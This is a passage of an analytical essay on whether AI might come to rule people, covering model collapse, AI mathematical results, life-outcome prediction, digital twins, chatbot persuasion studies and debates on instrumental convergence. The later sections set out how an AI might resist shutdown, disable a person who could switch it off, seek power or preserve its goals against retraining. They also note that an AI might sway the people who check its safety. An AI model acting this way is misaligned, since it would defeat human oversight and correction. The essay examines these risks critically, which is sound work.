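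Learning from results could work wherever they are quick and cheap to measure. Elsewhere, waiting for results limits how fast a system can learn. AlphaGo Zero could finish millions of games in three days, but a system that designs a five-year drug trial has to wait five years for the full results, however clever it is. Measurements are also easier to dispute than the result of a Go game. Someone's resting heart rate can fall because they're fitter or because they're taking a drug, and a system that learns only from the number has no basis for preferring fitness to the drug.

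### When models train on their own output

Training language models on generated text without any check can make their output much worse, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. After several generations, a model given a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

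Rare things disappear first because a model's output can miss them by chance. If an idea occurs in one text out of a thousand and a model writes a thousand texts, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains it. In that case, the next model has no example to learn from, and the idea is gone from every later generation. Small errors also accumulate, because each model copies the previous one's mistakes and adds its own.

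The experiment was unusually harsh because each generation discarded most or all of the human text. The damage was much smaller in the version that kept a random tenth of the original. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, the error grows without limit if each generation replaces the last one's data, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value if the data accumulates. *Pre-training under infinite compute* even reports a gain from self-distillation, in which a new model learns partly from the output of an earlier one of the same kind.

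The growing share of AI writing on the web is a nuisance for developers, but it is not about to make their models collapse. Developers have archives from before ChatGPT, they can filter what they collect, and a proof that passes the Lean proof checker is correct whoever wrote it. Filtering helps least in subjects such as history or moral argument, where no program can distinguish good text from merely fluent text. In those subjects, a model trained on other models' writing may well lose unusual views first.

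### Benchmarks and mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, is a harder test of the imitation argument than school competitions. The best system scored about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI released a corrected one in June 2026 that fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

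ARC-AGI-3 is less like schoolwork. It consists of short interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra, each with a different harness, the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the fair basis for comparing companies, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores are far above the 0.5 per cent that the best model managed in the spring. But the gap between them means that a benchmark score measures a model together with its software, and an ability that depends on the right software may not appear in a new setting.

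Unlike benchmark questions, open problems have no known answers, and companies have overstated their systems' results on them before. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes how OpenAI announced in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. Days later, the company Harmonic announced a solution to another Erdős problem. Its proof was real, but the system had solved the easier of two versions. In both cases a sceptic could fairly say that the system was searching human work or filling small gaps in it.

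That became much harder to say within a year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists the main events. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven million-dollar prize problems. In October it released 706 significant results at once, with Lean proofs for many of them and a warning that the others could contain errors.

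The origin of the Navier–Stokes result is disputed, which matters to the question of whether AI can do more than imitate people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, were already working on the problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Critics allege that it drew on unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If the critics are right, the machines finished a human idea impressively fast but did not come up with it themselves.

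On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Early reports called the claim unverified. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which runs Lean's main mathematics library, certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups ran several independent checkers on an export of the proof, so that nothing hidden in the original code could interfere.

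Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a team at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, later cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and MIT ran their own tests and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the proof as "found and formally verified" but says that understanding it is likely to be arduous. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

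It's less clear how much of the proof came from Claude. In his announcement, Alpöge writes that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and found the right situation to apply it to, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude contributed the length of a crucial chain of transformations, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on trusting him, but his is the only detailed account of who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude.

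Mathematicians also disagree about how new the ideas are. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating of Oxford on OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He found many things in it that people had toyed with but never put together, which sounds like the third kind of pooling in Abreu and colleagues' scheme. The November proof struck him at first glance as different, but Alpöge himself calls it a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though it's unfinished and has known problems. So the theorem may have been within human ability, though no human had proved it in 167 years of trying.

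A system trained on human writing can produce something better than human work, at least in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, goes further and expects people to look back on November as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental activity. That may be true, but what is hardest for people needn't be hardest for machines. Mathematics is also unusual because software can check a proof perfectly and almost for free. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

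In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's less comforting view that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test. Unfortunately, he adds, this includes making AI better at making AI. The two views are compatible, because on both of them machines will pull ahead in testable work, and how much of what matters is testable remains an open question.

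Forecasts made before these results may be too optimistic or too pessimistic. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and skilled forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another million-dollar problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, still regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has given several reasons over the years, and some have held up better than others.

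One argument is that errors build up. If each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would stay on course only 37 per cent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and it is hard to reconcile with the 76,000-line proof. Models trained by reinforcement learning often detect a wrong step and go back, and a checker such as Lean catches many of the mistakes they miss.

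LeCun's argument about the physical world is stronger. He calculates that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models take in as text. The child learns things from this that text mostly leaves out, such as the fact that people behind a door still exist. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems that would learn from video to predict what happens next in abstract terms, rather than pixel by pixel, and would use those predictions to plan.

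Counting bytes doesn't prove much, since children who are born blind grow up just as intelligent. Developers also no longer train their best systems only on text. But robots still lag far behind chatbots, which is roughly what LeCun's view would predict and what people who expect text alone to be enough have to explain. Part of the dispute is about what "language model" means. If it means a system that only predicts text, LeCun may be right, but that may not matter, because companies now combine such models with reinforcement learning, images, search and software tools. If he means that nothing built around a language model will be enough, the results of 2026 count against him in mathematics and leave the question open for physical and social life.

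### How much of the progress comes from data

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because even random moves in Go eventually produce a winner. Random text almost never produces a proof, so today's language models have to learn from mathematics that people wrote before they can produce anything a checker would reward. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof relied on a century and a half of published number theory.

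The growth of that record explains much less. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and September 2026, but people didn't write twenty times more mathematics in that period. Companies disclose too little for anyone to calculate exactly how much each cause contributed, but the likelier causes are more compute, more training against automatic checks, better software around the models and the use of thousands of agents at once. None of these would stop if people stopped adding to the web. A policy that only limited the collection of new text would therefore do little to slow progress in mathematics or programming.

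Human records could matter more for the other abilities in Bostrom's definition, such as wisdom and social skill. No program can verify that an argument was persuasive or that a negotiator judged the other side correctly. The only check is how people respond, and a system needs a record of those responses to learn from them.

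## What personal records let a system predict and influence

Technology companies already record how people respond to things, because their advertising businesses depend on this data. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2018), the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google and Meta treat human experience as free raw material. In her account, they record more behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to build software that predicts what people will do "now, soon, and later", and sell the predictions to other businesses.

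Zuboff thinks these companies have moved from predicting behaviour to shaping it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sends players around their neighbourhood to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid to have the game bring players to their doors. She expects this form of capitalism to end in a totalitarian order, where whoever holds enough records of people can predict their choices and steer them.

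Predicting what people will do and influencing it are separate abilities, though. A doctor can predict a patient's death but be unable to prevent it. A supermarket that puts chocolate next to the till influences its customers without knowing who they are. Similarly, a Pokémon Go creature outside a café will attract some players, and the café doesn't need to know which ones. Evidence that a company can do one is therefore weak evidence that it can do the other.

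### Predicting how a life will turn out

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran a large public test of prediction, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families with children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams records from each child's birth to age nine, such as family income, the parents' relationship and teachers' reports, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They kept some families' outcomes secret and used them to score the predictions.

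*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the teams predicting grades had 12,942 pieces of information per child and 2,121 children to learn from. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average for every child and 1 means perfect prediction, the best team scored 0.19. Its squared error was 81 per cent of the error from guessing the average, so its typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller (√0.81 = 0.9). Across the six outcomes, the best entries only slightly beat a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the team's technique.

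Other scoring methods can make the same predictions look impressive. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted. A program that predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right 94 per cent of the time but would fail to identify any family about to lose its home.

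More data and newer methods haven't clearly made life outcomes easier to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) extends the test to hundreds of outcomes, using many years of information on each person. Predictability was low across a broad range of them, and machine learning again did little better than a simple procedure. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports similar difficulty with births, even when researchers combine detailed surveys with official records on a whole population.

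The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark, where the state keeps detailed records on all of its roughly six million residents. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) turned eight years of these records into short sentences in an invented language, one for each event, such as a diagnosis, a pay rise or a move. Its model, life2vec, learned to fill in hidden words in these sentences, much as a language model learns from ordinary writing. Without being given the meaning of the hundred income levels, the model learned their order from how they occurred in people's lives.

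The researchers then used life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, which was 11 per cent better than earlier methods. In a test where half the people had died and the model was equally accurate for both halves, that score would mean it was right about 70 per cent of the time. It did better on people with more health events in their records, which suggests that part of its success came from identifying people who were already ill.

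Life histories and essays are also useful for prediction. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model that learned from about 65,000 life histories and beat traditional methods on a set of 18 tasks. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by British people born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education, and did about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. These are advances, but a method that beats its predecessors can still be wrong about many individuals.

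### Why a crowd is easier to predict than a person

Lundberg and colleagues explain the poor results by dividing the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is what happens to the person, X is everything in their record, and f(X) is the prediction. Some people will have identical records and still turn out differently. The first term on the right, irreducible error, measures how much their outcomes differ. The best possible prediction for them is their average outcome. The second term, learning error, measures how far f(X) is from that average.

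To find out where the irreducible error came from, the team interviewed 40 of the families. Two of the children had been affected by events that happened after age nine, when the last survey that the predictions could use was taken. One girl had a happy childhood, but her father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy whom the best model predicted would average 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

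Surprises like these partly cancel out in a large group. Suppose that pupils' grades typically differ from the predictions by 0.6 points, and that one pupil's surprise is unrelated to another's. The average grade of 10,000 pupils will then typically differ from its prediction by only 0.006 points (0.6/√10,000). This is why an insurer can set a sensible price without knowing who will have an accident. The surprises don't cancel out when one event affects everybody at once, as when a pandemic closes all the schools.

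Someone governing a population can do a lot with averages, such as estimating roughly how many people will resist a new tax without knowing which ones. But Zuboff's argument, like the idea of a machine that knows people better than they know themselves, is about individuals, and the formula implies a limit on predicting them that intelligence can't remove. A superintelligence could reduce the learning error, perhaps to almost nothing, but it would need different records, particularly more recent ones, to reduce the irreducible error.

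Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to work better over very short periods, such as a day, and for outcomes that tend to repeat. Advertisers often work in those conditions. Someone who has bought coffee at the same station every weekday for a year will probably buy it there tomorrow. Zuboff's "now" and "soon" are therefore more believable than her "later". None of these studies used a company's full set of searches, messages and locations, so they can't show how much such records would improve prediction. Lundberg and colleagues point out that companies and governments may hold more kinds of information on many more people than surveys do, but that this information may be less useful for prediction than survey answers.

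### Digital twins

Predicting how people will answer a question should be easier than predicting how their lives will go, because the answer doesn't depend on future events. Several research groups and companies now build "digital twins", language models given a lot of information about a real person and meant to answer as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, then filled in surveys. The researchers gave a language model different parts of this material, with the questions being tested removed, and asked it 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and other subjects. Two weeks later, the participants answered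 the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with both, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
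| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model the interview and surveys instead of demographic details closed about two-thirds of the gap between its accuracy and the person's own consistency. Much of that improvement didn't require a long file, since a model given a random fifth of the interview still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers.

The participants also played five games with real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The additional information they had given about themselves didn't help the model predict these choices. With all of that information, the model had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everyone.

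An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. That is the model's accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduced their own answers on a second attempt, not the share of answers the model got right. On the same measure, the current version's model would score 76 per cent (60.4/79.5) using only demographic details.

A harder test gave much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The accuracy measure gave credit for near misses, so even random answers scored 63 per cent. The twins scored 74.8 per cent and models given only demographic details scored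 74.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The twins were slightly better than the demographic models at predicting who would answer higher or lower than other people. The average correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

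The results probably differ mostly because Park and colleagues' questions were closer to what their records covered. They estimate that their interviews contained the explicit answer to about one scored question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the twins' files hardly covered. The current version of Park and colleagues' study also uses a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the records were most useful for predicting things close to what they contained.

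### Chatbots that try to change people's minds

A system can influence people without predicting what they will do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot talk with 76,977 British adults about political issues and try to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who'd had no such conversation. The researchers could change one thing at a time and measure how much it mattered.

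| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training compute (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, compared with just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Training for persuasion, in open-weight models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Personal information made the smallest difference, and no method of using it added more than one point. Instructions to give facts and evidence had about five times the effect. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

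The training for persuasion did depend on records of people. The researchers used over 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least a dozen possible replies for each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Records of how thousands of strangers had responded to arguments therefore increased persuasion several times more than information about the person in the conversation did.

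Detailed personal files could still be useful for influence despite these results. The chatbots given personal information had a person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party, but not years of private messages. Even the chatbots that started with no information could learn about the person during the conversation. The experiments also didn't test using records to decide whom to approach, which may be their most valuable use in practice, because the chatbots talked to whoever had signed up. For example, a fraudster with a list of recently widowed pensioners has an advantage even if he sends them all the same letter.

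*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared several leading models with human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by nearly 14. Among participants who started out opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

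The advantage came from speed and volume. An AI system replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write short replies at human speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate in the setups designed to persuade most.

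A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 study's political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

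### From a changed opinion to a controlled decision

These experiments paid their participants, and the political conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, most people have no reason to spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot. A persuader also needs access to the platforms where people talk, and the platforms' owners can demand proof of identity or block it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages vary far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are. A mediocre persuader with a huge audience may therefore achieve more than a brilliant one with a small audience.

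Chatbots that people already use every week avoid much of this problem, and they could return to a subject repeatedly. Nobody knows what effect that would have. Suppose each conversation shifts someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total levels off just below 17 points (10 + 4 + 1.6 + ...). With one a day and the same rate of fading, it would pass 100 points, the top of the scale, in under two weeks. That is impossible, so later conversations must add less than the first. These experiments didn't measure how much less, which determines whether constant contact is a nuisance or a serious source of power.

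They also gave the persuader no opponent. In an election, a voter might hear from both parties' chatbots, and two equally good persuaders could largely cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both parties rent the same model, the company that built it can tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Competition between the parties would do little to correct that bias.

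Even a successful persuader doesn't control the decision. If all five members of a company board opposed a plan, and each independently had a 48 per cent chance of changing sides after talking to an AI, the chance that at least three would switch is about 46 per cent. That would be an alarming amount of influence, and the estimate is probably too high, since directors with money at stake are likely to be harder to persuade than survey participants. But the plan would still fail more often than not, and a board that approved it could change its mind once the effect wore off. This influence falls short of making the AI a master in the sense used here, which requires having the final say and being impossible to remove.

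The studies do give evidence of a danger short of mastery. A shift of a few points could decide a close vote, and some decisions, such as dismantling a regulator, can't be undone if people later change their minds. An AI system could also use the same abilities to influence the few people who check whether it is safe to use, who would be listening to it as part of their job.

Personal records may matter most when they are used to coerce people rather than persuade them. Someone who knows a director's secret can threaten to publish it, and the director may vote as instructed without changing their opinion of the plan. A general model of how people respond to arguments can't supply that secret. None of these experiments tested threats, so their finding that personal information adds little applies only to argument.

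## Whether a mind without sex or ancestry would want to rule

Ruling requires a motive as well as an ability. A machine could be extremely good at influencing people and use that skill only when asked. Several well-known scientists think that a machine without an evolutionary past would have no wish to rule, however intelligent it became.

### Why intelligence doesn't imply ambition

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He argues that stories about AI taking over the world project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Despots exist, in his view, because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and intelligence does not require such circuits. He finds it telling that few technological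 prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in 2019, in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator". They write that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or claws, and doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. People confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. LeCun and Zador cite Asian elephants, another intelligent species, whose females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans, also intelligent, don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence,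 and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to dominate, since males and females of the same species differ so much. They are weaker evidence about testosterone in general, since female spotted hyenas, for example, outrank males. A sexless machine also isn't the same as a female one, so Pinker's remark about "female lines" is better read as a joke about his opponents than as a prediction.

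Pinker also reassured readers that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and that engineers would have plenty of time to learn from each small step. Those claims are hard to maintain after the jump in AI's mathematical ability between 2025 and 2026. But his distinction between being clever and wanting something doesn't depend on how fast AI advances.

One reply is that AI does have a kind of evolutionary history. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reports the view of Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, that competition between companies and between armed forces amounts to natural selection among AI systems. He expects it to make them selfish and eager to dominate. But selection favours whatever gets a system copied, and at present companies copy the systems that customers want. This is closer to dog breeding than to selection in the wild, and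 breeding made dogs easier to live with than wolves.

The comparison would fail if systems began to copy themselves without anyone choosing them. The writer Ellis Cashmore describes in Fair Observer how versions of an AI might compete for compute, and how the ones best at getting it would become more common, although nobody had programmed them to survive. Cashmore thinks nothing close to this exists today and that it probably never will.

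### How fetching coffee can lead to resisting shutdown

The more important reply, which grants everything Pinker says about intelligence and goals, is that people don't seek power only for enjoyment, but also because it helps them achieve other goals. A mayor who wants to build a hospital needs votes and money whether or not she likes being mayor. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that a machine built for any purpose would likewise have a reason to pursue means such as resources, continued operation and freedom from interference. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

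*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook argument that set this idea against LeCun and Zador's article. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot can expect a reward of 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best plan is to press it. Russell argued that this result requires no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

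LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards in its objective. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for disabling someone would be enough, because pressing the button would then be worth 0.95, less than the 0.99 the robot gets by not pressing it. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 10 per cent, not pressing it would be worth only 0.90, and pressing it would again be the better plan. A safeguard of this kind has to outweigh every incentive to do harm that the machine will ever have, including ones its designers haven't thought of.

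LeCun also pointed out that the robot's reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good answer for short tasks, but it doesn't help with a goal that is never finished, such as keeping a company profitable. He also said that designers could add new terms to an objective when problems appeared, that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought Russell's worry about such defending machines was that they would carry weapons and could have badly chosen goals of their own.

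Zador objected that attacking people is a strange way to get coffee. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which works but isn't the answer anyone would expect. A robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, he argued, and one powerful enough to withstand it could protect its off switch with an impenetrable force field instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent. Even if such a machine harmed no one, people would already have lost some of the control that keeps it from becoming their master.

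LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped using clicks as its objective years earlier, as an example of how easily people can correct a machine's goals. Russell took this as evidence for his side, because a company with very able engineers had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective and had found out only after using it. Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ mainly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with something like a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the goals right, but Russell wasn't, because of what might happen in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases.

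### Why most random goals favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many of a machine's possible goals would give it reason to avoid shutdown. They wanted to show that the worry about machines seeking power doesn't come from treating them like people.

The simplest version has four outcomes. If the machine accepts being switched off, it gets "off". If it stays on, it can choose between A, B and C. If each outcome is given a random score in the same way, each is equally likely to score highest, so "off" comes top a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters, the machine's favourite outcome is one it can reach only by staying on.

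The result doesn't depend on how the scores are drawn. Any four different scores, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest score goes to "off" in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use reshufflings like these to define "most" goals, so they don't have to assume a probability for each goal.

If a machine that stays on can reach n outcomes, the share of goals that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), or 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99.9 per cent for 999. In one of the paper's examples, Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player dies if a ghost catches it. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual points with arbitrary goals. Most of those goals still give the player a reason to avoid the ghosts, because dying leaves it with one final screen instead of the thousands of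 situations it could reach alive.

One definition of power is the average score a machine could achieve from a given position across many possible goals. If the scores for each outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a machine with only one outcome left averages 0.5, while a machine that can choose the better of two averages about 0.67. More options raise the average, so by this definition keeping options open is a way of seeking power.

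The calculation depends on the machine being patient. In one of the paper's examples, a machine that maximizes only its next reward has no preference between a path with few later options and a path with many, because each path begins with a single step. The theorem about shutdown covers machines that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. Developers who want systems to work on their own for months are building machines closer to that case, though no real system is perfectly patient or always finds the best plan.

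Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet know when a machine that seeks power in their sense would take power from anyone else. A machine can keep its options open by staying switched on in an empty room. To conclude that it would rule people, we need further assumptions about what it could gain from them or lose to them.

### How much random goals would really have in common

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines those further assumptions in *Instrumental Divergence*. He notes the obvious objection that a machine trained for a task will probably want to do that task, rather than have a goal picked at random from all possible goals. He assumes random goals anyway to see how much follows from them, and finds that surprisingly little does.

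Gallow distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is wise to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take a long time and he would likely fail. Similarly, power could be useful to a machine that had no good reason to pursue it. If its only goal is to bring you milk as quickly as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the milk.

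He also proves that if a machine makes a single choice between two actions, random goals are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the three-quarters result, where the extra 25 percentage points come entirely from the machine's freedom to pick its favourite of A, B and C later. If chance picked instead, staying on would be worth the average of three random scores and "off" would be worth one random score, so the odds would be even.

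Gallow accepts that this freedom produces a bias. He describes a game in which a machine called Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If her desires are random, she will probably wait, because one of the many later prizes is likely to suit her better. But this bias towards having more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines a second game in which Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if she lives. Roulette offers more choices later, so random desires make her more likely to play.

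An agent may, however, have reason to preserve its goals. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change her desires and be certain to choose the first. If the three possible results are equally likely to be her favourite, keeping her desires gives her a two-in-three chance of getting it. A machine like this might resist being switched off by people who wanted to retrain it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by three philosophers, argues instead that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

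Gallow's last point is that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Similarly, random goals could make a machine somewhat more likely to remove humanity than to take up gardening, but the chance that it would remove humanity could still be tiny.

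In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of what Gallow rejects. He agrees that we often can't tell which of two options gives a machine more power without knowing its goals. Whether control of a bank is more useful than control of a telescope, for example, depends on the purpose. He argues that this problem shrinks as a machine gets closer to absolute power, because absolute power would let it bring about whatever outcome it likes best.

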